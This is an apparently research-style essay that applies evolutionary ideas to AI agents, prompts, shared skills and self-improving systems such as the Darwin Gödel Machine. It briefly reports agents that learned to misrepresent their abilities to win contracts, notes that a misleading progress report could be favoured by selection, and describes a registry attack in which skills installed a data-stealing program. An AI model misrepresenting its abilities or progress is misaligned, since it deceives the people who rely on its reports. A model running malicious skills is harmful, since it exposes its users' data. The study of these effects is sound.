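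In Anthropic's search for unknown enzymes, researchers prompted around 950 agents to search a huge DNA database (Bassi 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the agents as instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running its models as agents. The agents surveyed one family of enzymes across 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. The figure of 950 counts the agents assigned to this one search, and they may not all have run at once. Having many agents is useful for such work even if they are identical, because each can examine different sequences.

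Some projects report sessions instead. A session is a single run of an agent on a piece of work, and a later session normally starts with a new context. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) reports that Claude took roughly 2,000 sessions to build a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. Harvard Physics lists a particle-physics calculation by Matt Schwartz that took Claude Code 102 tasks, 270 sessions and about 36 million tokens, an average of about 133,000 tokens per session. These are totals for whole projects, so they don't show whether the sessions ran side by side or one after another.

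Each of these figures comes from a single project, so none estimates the worldwide number of deployed agents, which is certainly much larger. Adding them up would mix agents running at one moment with sessions spread over days or weeks. Even an exact total would help little in judging selection, because it wouldn't show how many heritable types there are. Ten agents whose owners have each edited the prompt make up ten heritable types, more than ten thousand agents with the same model and prompt, which make up only one.

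### What an instance can leave behind

In Mishra-Sharma's own project, files carried information from one session to the next. Over several days, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts statistical properties of the Big Bang's afterglow. The program was meant to match an established one to within 0.1%, and Claude got to within 1% on its various outputs. Claude kept a progress file with the current state, the finished tasks and the approaches that had failed. An entry might record that one numerical method could not handle the equations and that another had replaced it. Mishra-Sharma warns that without notes on failures, Claude will retry the same failed approaches in later sessions. A second file contained the plan and the rules for the project. A person drafted it with Claude's help, and Claude could edit it as it worked.

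*Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) measured what happens when agents lack such notes. Across 107 coding sessions on one software project, agents relearned 68 facts on different tasks. In 59 of those sessions, they learned the same fact, that they must build a certain package before running the tests. The article appears on the blog of Dosu, which sells shared memory for agents and so has an interest in showing that the problem is large. Still, the repeated discovery is a good example of fast turnover with no inheritance.

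The routes by which information can outlast an instance, or at least leave it, differ in who can use them.

| Route | Who writes | Who reads | How much is kept | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress file | The agent, during a session | The next session on the same project | Selected notes; the rest of the context is lost | One line of successors |
| Instruction file | A person, and sometimes the agent | Every session on the project | The whole text, until someone edits it | All later sessions on the project |
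| Shared store | Many agents, or a program that summarises their sessions | Any agent with access | Selected facts, including mistaken ones | Everyone with access |
| Messages | A running agent | Other agents in its group | Whatever the sender includes | Mostly agents running at the same time |
| Instructions to a subagent | The agent that starts the subagent | That subagent | The description of its task | One offspring, which usually reports back and ends |

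A progress file creates generations, since session 40 inherits notes from session 39, but usually only in a single line. If each set of notes leads to one successor, no set leaves more successors than another, and the selection term in the Price equation is zero. Any improvement in the notes, however large, is in the transmission term. Selection would begin if a user ran several attempts with different notes, abandoned the worst and continued from copies of the best. The 2,000 sessions on the compiler also contributed to one body of code rather than competing with each other.

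Subagents come closest to offspring in the biological sense. An agent with a large task can start further instances and write instructions for each. This fits Godfrey-Smith's definition of reproduction, because each subagent has a definite parent. But the line is generally very short. An agent that starts fifty subagents has no grandchildren unless they start subagents of their own. Once the subagents have reported their results, the next customer's task begins from the original prompt, so even instructions that work well are dead-end replicators in Dawkins's terms.

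Messages reach many more readers but carry only a small part of what agents produce. During the Navier–Stokes effort, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 tokens per message. Even if messages averaged a thousand tokens, they would have made up only about 2% of the agents' output. Agents can also pass on information that their developers did not plan for. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI with roughly 1,200 agents, in which separate agents left messages that others used.

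### Notes that everyone can read

OpenAI first encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from every group and turn them into new prompts. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had received such guidance. Before that, nearly 100 agents had spent about 50 hours solving a related problem without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. OpenAI then moved agents from other mathematical problems to Navier–Stokes and included that solution in their prompts. The successful group therefore drew on the work of many others and had no single parent group. *The Station* (2025) describes a more permanent arrangement, a simulated research community in which agents choose their own projects and build on a cumulative history.

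Sharing of this kind raises average performance but shrinks the differences that selection acts on. The shop's four prompts had success rates of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and their selection term was 7.5 percentage points. Suppose the agents using them first read a common store of notes, which moves each agent halfway towards the best. Their success rates become 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%, so the average rises from 75% to 82.5% before the shop drops or copies anything. If the shop then drops the worst prompt and doubles the best, as before, the selection term is only 3.75 points. If the notes brought all four to 90%, the selection term would be zero.

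This is good for the shop, because its agents are better than selection alone would have made them in one round. But predicting how the agents will change requires looking at what gets into the store. If useful notes survive repeated summaries while others drop out, the notes are competing with one another and the agents only read them. A generation is then one rewrite of the store, even if thousands of instances read it between rewrites. The same applies to skills that people publish for any agent to load.

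Sharing may also stop at some boundary. If each shop has a shared store for its own agents, differences disappear within shops but persist between them. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) gives a small example. In groups of simple rule-based agents, individuals copied the numerical strategies of those with higher payoffs, with small mutations. In groups of language-model agents, members proposed norms in ordinary language and voted on them. Every member then received the winning norm, which guided the group's later decisions. Because all members of a group had the same norm after the vote, selection on norms would have to act on whole groups.

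Mistakes spread through a shared store as easily as discoveries do. Dosu made pages from its agents' findings, and Dolezal found incorrect file paths in them, along with a claim that its citation didn't support. A mistake in one agent's private notes handicaps that agent, and comparing it with the others may reveal the mistake. If all the agents read the same mistake, there is no unaffected agent to compare them with.

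Notes also differ from genes in that an agent can write down what it learned during its own work. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired improvements Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao compare Lamarckian adaptation with purely Darwinian evolution, which can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start. Lamarckian adaptation does not have this limitation, because every lineage can move towards the best behaviour by learning. It is also faster than Darwinian evolution when learning is effective enough.

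This supports the expectation that agents with memory will change quickly, but it means that differences in copying explain less of the change. Learning and selection can also move notes in different directions. Learning moves them towards whatever the agent is trying to improve, which for Mishra-Sharma's agent was agreement with the established program, while selection moves them towards whatever makes people or programs keep and copy them. A misleading progress report could do well under selection if it persuaded a manager to continue a project, even though it would be useless to an agent trying to fix the code.

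### The donor game

Much of the recent work on inheritance among language-model agents began with a game about generosity in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Twelve agents each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents form random pairs, and one agent in each pair gives up any amount it chooses while the other receives twice that amount. Everyone becomes rich if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its units and accepting gifts. No two agents meet twice, so a giver cannot expect the recipient to return the favour. The giver sees only how generous the recipient was in the previous round, how generous the recipient's partner had been in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds back.

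Before playing, each agent writes a strategy in one sentence. After twelve rounds, the six agents with the most resources go on to the next generation and six new agents replace the others. The new agents see the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice to create their own strategy. The process runs for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes ran the game twice in each generation so that every agent was a recipient in the final round once. Otherwise, the last gifts would have decided who survived.

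All the agents in a run used the same model, and their first strategies differed only because of random sampling. In the shop, such differences disappear when the chat ends. In this experiment, the experimenters saved each strategy as text and showed the successful ones to newcomers, so a random difference in the first generation could affect the tenth.

The results depended strongly on the model. Averaged over five runs each, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and much richer over the generations, those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and those based on GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative. In each model's best run, the average share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Cooperation failed in two of the five Claude runs. In those two, the first generation gave away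 an average of 44% and 47% of its resources, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three where cooperation succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation collapses below some threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish this.

In another version, an agent could spend some of its resources to take away twice as much from the recipient. Claude's agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters and ended somewhat richer than without the option. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% and ended much poorer.

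The strategies grew longer over the generations. One Claude strategy from the first generation began with a gift of 40% and then averaged the gifts it had observed, within fixed limits. One from the tenth began with 62% and had gained separate weights for different past gifts, a penalty for stinginess and small random adjustments. It also called for larger gifts in the last 14% of rounds. That rule never took effect because no agent knew how many rounds there would be, which suggests that inherited text can accumulate useless parts, as genomes do.

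A newcomer in this game reads the advice of all six survivors, so it has no single parent. Suppose the survivors give away 40%, 44%, 48%, 52%, 56% and 60%, and every newcomer adopts the average, 50%. Selection still has its full effect on the average, because the strategies of the six losers are gone. But the newcomers don't differ from one another, and if all later generations worked this way, selection would soon have no variation to act on. New variation must come from the way the model rewrites the advice.

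### What rewriting does to the text

That rewriting could also explain part of the result. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may tend to revise strategies in those directions whichever agents survive. There were also signs of selection, since more generous agents had the advantage in six generations of the best Claude run but only two of the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes did not separate the two influences, which would have required testing new agents' strategies against a fixed population.

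Transmission-chain studies, in which each participant passes a story to the next as in the game of telephone, examine rewriting without selection. Vallinder and Hughes summarise two that used language models. Acerbi and Stubbersfield found in 2023 that models, like people, preferentially passed on social and negative information. Perez and colleagues found in 2024 that stories stayed much the same for a while and then changed abruptly, and that the outcome depended on the rewriting instructions. The stories also became more alike when more of the models were connected to one another, as one would expect if sharing weakens the differences between lines.

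Small losses add up over repeated rewritings. If each rewriting preserves 95% of the details in a note, fewer than half remain after fourteen. A consistent tendency in the rewriting also makes separate lines converge. If every rewriting moves a prompt halfway towards the style the model tends to produce, two prompts that start 40 points apart on some scale are 20 points apart after one rewriting and 5 after three, regardless of which works better. A program that copies a file unchanged avoids both problems, so the fidelity of an agent's memory depends mostly on whether later sessions preserve the notes or summarise them again.

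Pilgrim and colleagues included populations with random replacement in their market experiment to settle the doubt left by Vallinder and Hughes. In those populations the average answer grew from 310 to 383 tokens, which could have been chance. In the market that fined wrong answers, the average reached 443 tokens, but this could not be distinguished from the result in the random populations, so the longer answers may be due more to rewriting than to selection. The higher accuracy in that market, and the shorter and less accurate answers in the market that charged for tokens, differed clearly enough from the random populations to count as effects of selection.

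Each new agent in this experiment had one parent, so Pilgrim and colleagues could also trace its ancestry back to one of the twenty founders. The market that charged for tokens replaced an average of 1.99 agents per round, almost exactly as many as in the random populations. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants in the random populations, compared with only 1.3 in the market. In eight of the ten market runs, the entire final population descended from one founder, which never happened under random replacement. Turnover was nearly the same, so the difference came from the rule that determined which agents went bankrupt and which ones the experimenters copied.

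Nearly two-thirds of the founding lines disappeared even under random replacement, about what chance alone would produce after fifty replacements in a population of twenty. The inherited text, which anyone can read, offers further evidence of selection. Late prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the market that fined errors included instructions to double-check calculations.

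### Later experiments with inherited strategies

Text can also change in undesirable ways without agents being replaced. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their performance. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. No agent's line displaced another's, so this was learning within lines. Selection could spread such instructions further if owners copied the agents that won the most contracts.

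Experiments have given mixed results on whether selection favours cooperation. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which simulated human evolution with language-model agents, selection consistently favoured cooperative agents. Agents that cared about everyone and agents that returned favours survived most reliably, although the most successful type depended on how demanding it was to make moral judgments.

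*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result with three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Its agents played three games in which individual and common interests conflict, such as one about using a shared resource. Users saw how well their peers' agents did and copied the successful set-ups. In large groups, selfish strategies came to dominate all three games and everyone ended up badly off. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games.

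The two simulations put agents in different situations, so both results can be right. The one with imitating users is closer to how people choose agents, but it leaves out brand loyalty and the difficulty of switching, both of which would slow the spread of a successful set-up.

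## Prompts, scaffolds and skills copied from user to user

An agent's own notes mostly stay within one project, but people share prompts, scaffolds and skills with strangers. Many of these files are public on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Someone who wants a skill can copy the file by hand, fork the repository that contains it (make a linked copy of the whole project), or install it from a registry, a public catalogue of skills. On skills.sh, which *@skills* (2026) calls the dominant registry, installation takes a single command. Other people start from a template or have a model write a first draft. Only some of these methods produce a file that descends from an earlier skill.

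### One skill from copy to copy

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, traced a spreadsheet skill from one GitHub collection to another. The second owner kept the original instructions, about 10,600 characters, unchanged and added about 2,700 more, including an instruction to read another file from their personal set-up.

If a third person copies the edited skill, that copy will contain the added text, while copies of the original won't. Each copy then resembles its parent more than other spreadsheet skills. The edit supplies variation, and exact copying of everything else supplies inheritance. When people choose between the versions, they may copy one more often than the other. If ten people copy the edited skill for every one who copies the original, the added text will become common, even among people who don't have the file it refers to.

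This would be selection for the added text only if people preferred the edited skill because of what that text did. If they chose it because its owner was better known, or because it came in a bundle with other skills, the text would spread without being selected for. Biologists call this hitchhiking when a gene spreads because it sits next to a favoured one.

The size of the edits varies greatly. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user copied a 20,056-character skill for Word documents unchanged. In a third, the copy of a 17,056-character skill for making animated images had one new line. A skill for finding security holes changed almost completely, because its second author moved all 26 blocks of code into separate files and left links to 24 smaller skills. The header still had the first author's name, which confirmed where the skill came from.

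### How much copying there is

Zhu and colleagues looked for copies among 137,470 skills from SkillsMP, a registry that indexes skills on GitHub. Exact duplicates made up 14.6%. To find altered copies, they built a detector that compares the header, prose and code of two skills and estimates the probability that they are versions of the same skill. They trained it on 150 pairs of known copies and 150 pairs of unrelated skills. At a strict threshold, the detector matched 66.8% of the skills with at least one other, and 95.3% of the matching pairs had different authors. Within families of skills with similar names, 97% of the pairs were altered versions rather than identical copies.

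The 66.8% figure may be too high. The detector scored about five billion pairs, so a false-alarm rate of only one in 10,000 would produce 500,000 false matches, about half of the 1.06 million it found. A test set with 150 unrelated pairs is far too small to rule out that rate. Some of the copying also comes from mirrors, which are accounts that republish other people's skills in bulk. Without the ten most prolific accounts, the share of skills with a match falls to 56.1%.

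Even exact copies are hard to count. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) examined 1,434,046 skills from the same registry in June 2026, and only 0.52% were identical to another. A larger sample should contain more duplicates because it is more likely to include both copies. The difference must therefore come from which files the registry listed or how each team counted them. Small automatic changes can also hide copies from a test for identical files. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a mirror's copy of an Anthropic skill that differs from the original only by one added line containing an identification number.

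Many software projects also keep instructions for coding agents, usually in files named AGENTS.md, which agents from several companies read, or CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's Claude Code reads. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects in October 2026 and found at least one of these files in 26.3% of them. There was little copying, as only 1.0% of the 5,998 sets of instructions were near-duplicates of another owner's file, and 3.4% shared a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners.

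Jiang and Nam (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, compared single lines in the rule files of 401 projects that used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and found that 28.7% were duplicates. Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from comparing lines instead of paragraphs, because short, generic lines match far more easily.

Jiang and Nam traced some of the duplicated lines to the documentation of software that a project relied on, to similar projects and to public collections of templates. Project owners duplicated instructions about how the model should behave more often than facts about the project, presumably because one project's facts are useless to another. People therefore often copy a passage instead of a whole file. In Zarzycki's census, 32 sets of instructions contained the same guidelines for coding agents. A file assembled from three sources has three parents,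 and a passage can spread among files that have nothing else in common.

### Edits and lifetimes

Owners also change files that nobody else copies. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) examined an older type of Cursor rule file. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the histories of skills from 1,500 repositories.

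| Study | Sample | Edited at least once | Time between edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 12,110 rule files, mostly from small projects | 32.7% | Median of 18.7 hours within a file's first 30 days |
| Wang and colleagues | 7,959 skills | At least 40% | Median of under three days |
| Jiang and Nam | Rule folders of 281 projects that had edited them | All, by definition | Mean of 16 days |
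| Zarzycki | Instructions of 5,942 popular projects | 81.8% | Not measured |

Popular projects edit their instructions much more often than small ones. Most edits are minor. Half of the changes that Sun and colleagues examined affected fewer than ten lines, and the median revised skill in Wang and colleagues' sample gained only 18 words between its first and last versions. *Agent READMEs* (2025), which covers 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects, also found frequent small additions. Models make some of the edits, and 37.6% of the saved changes to skills carried the signature of an AI agent or another bot.

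In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills that each had more than three saved changes. Even in this group, most skills received limited maintenance, and frequent editing was concentrated in a few complex, project-specific skills. Those skills are presumably the least useful to other people, so the fastest-changing skills may be among the least copied.

A file that its owner edits in place forms a single line of versions that don't compete with one another, as an agent's progress file does. According to Sun and colleagues, 95.8% of the rule files were each handled by only one person, so most changed only as their owner decided.

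Scaffolds can change even faster. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became very popular in early 2026. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 16,832 saved changes to its code in May, or more than 500 a day. But these changes accumulate in one shared program, so users who update it all receive the same new version. Competition takes place earlier, when OpenClaw's developers choose which of the changes proposed by programmers to include. Xiong and Zhang retrieved 54,118 of these proposals.

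Rapid changes to a scaffold don't necessarily improve it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran the same model with 35 successive scaffold releases. Tokens per task rose by more than 70%, but the share of tasks solved didn't increase significantly.

Published skills last much longer than the time between edits. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, had 65,175 skills on June 22, 2026, and 97.54% of them were still there on July 14. If skills kept disappearing at that rate, half would remain after about 20 months. In March, ClawHub had only 33,399 skills, so most new skills added to the total instead of replacing old ones. A poor skill can stay in such a registry even after people stop using it. It is less clear how long instruction files last, because Zarzycki's census missed any that projects had deleted.

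File names have changed faster than the text inside. In Zarzycki's census, 73.7% of the projects that adopted agent instructions between January and August 2025 began with CLAUDE.md, compared with only 17.1% of those that have adopted them since May 2026. Another 396 projects turned an existing CLAUDE.md into a pointer to AGENTS.md, usually moving the text across. Counting only new files would show rapid turnover even where the old instructions had survived under another name.

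### Unequal popularity

By June 2026, users had downloaded ClawHub's skills about 62 million times. Half of the skills had 515 downloads or fewer, while the top 10% accounted for 46.93% of all downloads and the top 1% for 21.36%.

If each download counted as one offspring, ClawHub's effective population size would be at most about 11,500, less than a fifth of the number of skills. This estimate treats skills within each popularity band as equally popular, and any differences within the bands would lower it. An effective population of 11,500 is still large enough for selection to favour quite small improvements, provided better skills attract more downloads.

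There is little evidence that they do. On ClawHub, 77.86% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, so users had few opinions to go by. Skills.sh ranks skills by number of installs, which can turn a lucky start into lasting popularity. Xiong and Zhang also tested seven features, including downloads, stars and the number of versions, and found that none consistently predicted which skills would stay on ClawHub. Across all skills, those that stayed had more downloads than those that didn't, but the reverse was true among skills that already existed in March.

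Zhu and colleagues found another sign of weak selection in SkillsMP, where less complete skills remained in the registry alongside more complete ones. In families of at least three similarly named skills, 67% of the skills had an alternative that scored at least as high on length, number of code blocks and coverage in prose, and higher on at least one of these. But completeness is a poor measure of quality, since a shorter skill may work just as well and use fewer tokens.

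Most people who install a skill probably use it without publishing a version of their own, so the installed copy usually has no descendants, which makes it a dead-end replicator in Dawkins's sense.

Popularity is even less closely tied to copying in stores of custom chatbots. Since November 2023, OpenAI has let users create custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, with their own instructions. A 5% sample in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) contained nearly 9,000 GPTs after one month and about 12,500 after two, before growth slowed. In both stores that *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) covers, over 80% of GPTs had fewer than 100 conversations. Some later disappeared, and *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) suggests that their creators or OpenAI had removed them. Using a GPT doesn't give the user a copy of its instructions, so even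 a popular one is copied only if someone writes an imitation.

### The same text on another model

Computers copy text exactly, but the effect of a prompt depends on the model that reads it. Wang and colleagues tested this with rules that people had added to skills, such as an instruction to run a particular command. They gave 16 models requests to which the rule applied, along with the skill from either before or after the rule was added. With the new version, every model followed the rule more often, by 34 to 45 percentage points. Older and newer models from the same family benefited about equally. In a test with four agents that could run commands and edit files, the agents took the required action more often, by 16 to 36 points.

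Prompts tuned to one model are less reliable on others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts that worked best for one model on other models, using 559 chess puzzles. Across 49 combinations, results improved in 31, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in two. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a prompt tuned for another model lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference by an average of 1.4%, though the models still gave the same answer as before to about nine questions in ten.

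Other experiments found that tuned prompts transfer only partly between models. The prompts that *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but less, and occasionally they did worse than the untuned prompt. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned prompts to help Qwen3.5-9B separate intertwined conversations, and some of them did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B. According to *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), Voronov and colleagues found in 2024 that the best prompt templates don't carry over between models, even within one model family.

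How well a prompt works on other models also depends on the model it was prepared for. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts shortened for Gemma 2 9B averaged 96.7% for meeting the task's requirements when used on five other models. Prompts shortened for some other models were much less portable.

Wang and colleagues' rules probably did well because they supplied names a model can't guess. Most of the benefit came from rules that named a command or file the old skill hadn't mentioned. Project facts like these are likely to remain useful after a model upgrade, but carefully tuned wording may not, because it often compensates for weaknesses the new model may not have. None of these experiments moved an entire scaffold from one model to another, so they don't show how well scaffolds transfer.

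When a model is upgraded, prompts can lose most of the advantage they gained through selection, even if their text is inherited unchanged. In the earlier example, the online shop raised the average success rate of its prompts from 75% to 82.5% by dropping the worst and copying the best. If prompts' success rates on the old and new models have a correlation of only 0.3, and vary as much between prompts on both models, about 2.3 of those 7.5 points will carry over.

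The advantage may be small to begin with. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested real instruction files from three Python projects with two agents. The files could change what the agents did but never turned a near miss into a success. Three projects are too few to be conclusive, but if such results are common, project owners have little evidence of which instructions work best and will choose what to copy for other reasons.

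### Parents and generations

In Zarzycki's census, 33.1% of the instruction sets contained text from a generator, a software tool or a source shared with other projects, or were created in a change signed by an AI agent. The other two-thirds had no sign of where their text came from. Their owners may have written them from scratch, or copied them and altered them until no obvious trace was left.

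Some instruction files have a known origin but weren't copied from another user's file. Claude Code has a command, /init, that examines a project and writes a first version of its instructions. Signatures of this command or a similar one appeared in 15.8% of the sets. These files resemble one another because the same generator wrote them, much as the shop's chats resemble one another because they share a model and prompt. If one owner improves such a file, the next file that the command writes for someone else will be no better. Next.js, a program for building websites, also inserts the same warning into the instruction files of 44 projects. Each copy comes directly from Next.js and has no descendants unless someone copies the warning from that file.

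Similarity between skills can easily be mistaken for inheritance, as an attack on the ClawHub registry shows. In January 2026, attackers uploaded more than 1,200 malicious skills. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills, from three accounts, that installed the same data-stealing program. Many other skills closely resembled these, but only three of them contained the malicious instructions. Most of the resemblance came from the harmless skills that the attackers had used as cover. The malicious instructions seem to have spread mostly because attackers published them repeatedly, rather than because ordinary users copied them.

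Zhu and colleagues warn that their detector can't show which of two similar skills came first, or whether two people wrote them independently. Only the GitHub forks provided clear evidence of descent. None of these studies includes a family tree of skills or instruction files over many rounds of copying, so the number of real generations hasn't been measured.

The short history of skills sets a rough limit on how far a variant could have spread. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, about sixty weeks before December 2026. If people copied the latest copy every week, a lineage could now be sixty generations long. To take over a population of 137,470 skills in that time, a new variant would need an advantage of about 48% per generation, so small improvements could not have spread that far through copying alone.

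Some differences in copying are much larger. The average skill in ClawHub's top 1% has about 20,000 downloads, roughly forty times the median. If altered copies of those skills inherited even a small part of this success, selection could change the population within a few generations. Testing this would require knowing the parent of each new skill, and skills usually don't record it. Zhu and colleagues recommend that registries start tracking where skills come from.

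## Automated searches that breed prompts and agent code

Researchers have built programs that breed prompts and agent code and, unlike skill registries, record every parent. These records show how many generations it took to change an agent and how much the agent improved.

An early example is Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues introduced in 2023. It bred both prompts and the instructions a language model followed to rewrite them. Later systems breed whole programs, including agent scaffolds.

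### The common loop

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, is typical of the group. A person supplies a first program and a scoring function, which tests a program and returns one or more numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the steps that the system then repeats:

1. It draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
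2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model answers with replacements, each consisting of a passage from the parent's code and new text for that passage.
4. The system makes these replacements in a copy of the parent, which produces a child.
5. It scores the child and, if the result is promising, adds the child to the database as a possible parent.

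Every line that the model doesn't replace passes to the child unchanged, so inheritance is part of the design. The model supplies the variation, and the scores determine which programs have offspring. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) says that only correct, high-ranking programs enter the database. The loop is more like crop breeding than natural selection because a person decides in advance what counts as success, though *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as mimicking natural selection.

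A child program can inherit the solutions its parent found as well as its parent's code. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve bred programs that searched for solutions to a mathematical problem. The results improved when each child started from its parent's best solution, which is Lamarckian inheritance. Each program ran for about five hours on one graphics chip, so a lineage could go through at most about five generations a day, however many chips ran in parallel.

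### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. Its system breeds coding agents that edit their own scaffolds, while the weights of the underlying models stay fixed.

The system starts with one simple agent and builds up an archive. The chance that an agent in the archive becomes the next parent is proportional to

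w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of test tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. If neither has children, an agent that solves 50% of tasks is about 10.5 times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has ten working children, the two are about equally likely.

OpenAI's o1 model then reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

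One run on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, produced 80 new agents in about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Of these, 51.3% could still edit code and joined the archive, which ended with about 42 agents, including the first. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

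Only six edits separate the first SWE-bench agent from the best one. One made the agent try again if it had changed nothing or only the test files. Three others let it view part of a file, replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file, and summarise long conversations. The last two made it write several solutions, choose the best and learn from earlier attempts. Two agents in this line scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

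Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of the exercises.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
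| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

When the latest working agent is always the parent, children inherit every change, but scores do not affect which agents reproduce. This setup, with inheritance but almost no selection, achieved very little, even though a capable model was proposing the changes. When the first agent makes all the edits, selection still works, but better agents cannot use their skills to write better children. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the differences in that column are probably not due to luck.

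The experiment also tested whether an entire scaffold keeps its advantage on another model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first SWE-bench agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. But the best Polyglot agent, bred with o3-mini, raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point each. A scaffold's advantage can therefore depend on the model as much as a prompt's does.

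### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to prompts. It tries a prompt on a few examples and shows a model what happened, including the scores and any error messages. The model then rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better than its parent on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to the pool.

GEPA raised the average score of the small model Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9 on six tasks, including answering questions from several documents and solving mathematical problems. It used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts at individual examples per task. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000 attempts per task. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2.

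GEPA used most of its trials to compare prompts rather than to find ideas for new ones. On a task about protecting private information, the best prompt was the eleventh that GEPA added to the pool after the original. It was therefore at most eleven steps of descent from the original, although the search needed many more trials.

GEPA chooses parents from the prompts that have the top score on at least one example, and favours those that lead on many. A prompt that handles only one kind of question well can still become a parent. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the best four.

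Agrawal and colleagues also tried recombination. When a system uses separate prompts for different steps, GEPA can take them from different lines. This raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4. Prompts bred on Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the gain from prompts bred on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

### AIDE²

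Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared within about a year. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) mentions the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent together with its descendants, and Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

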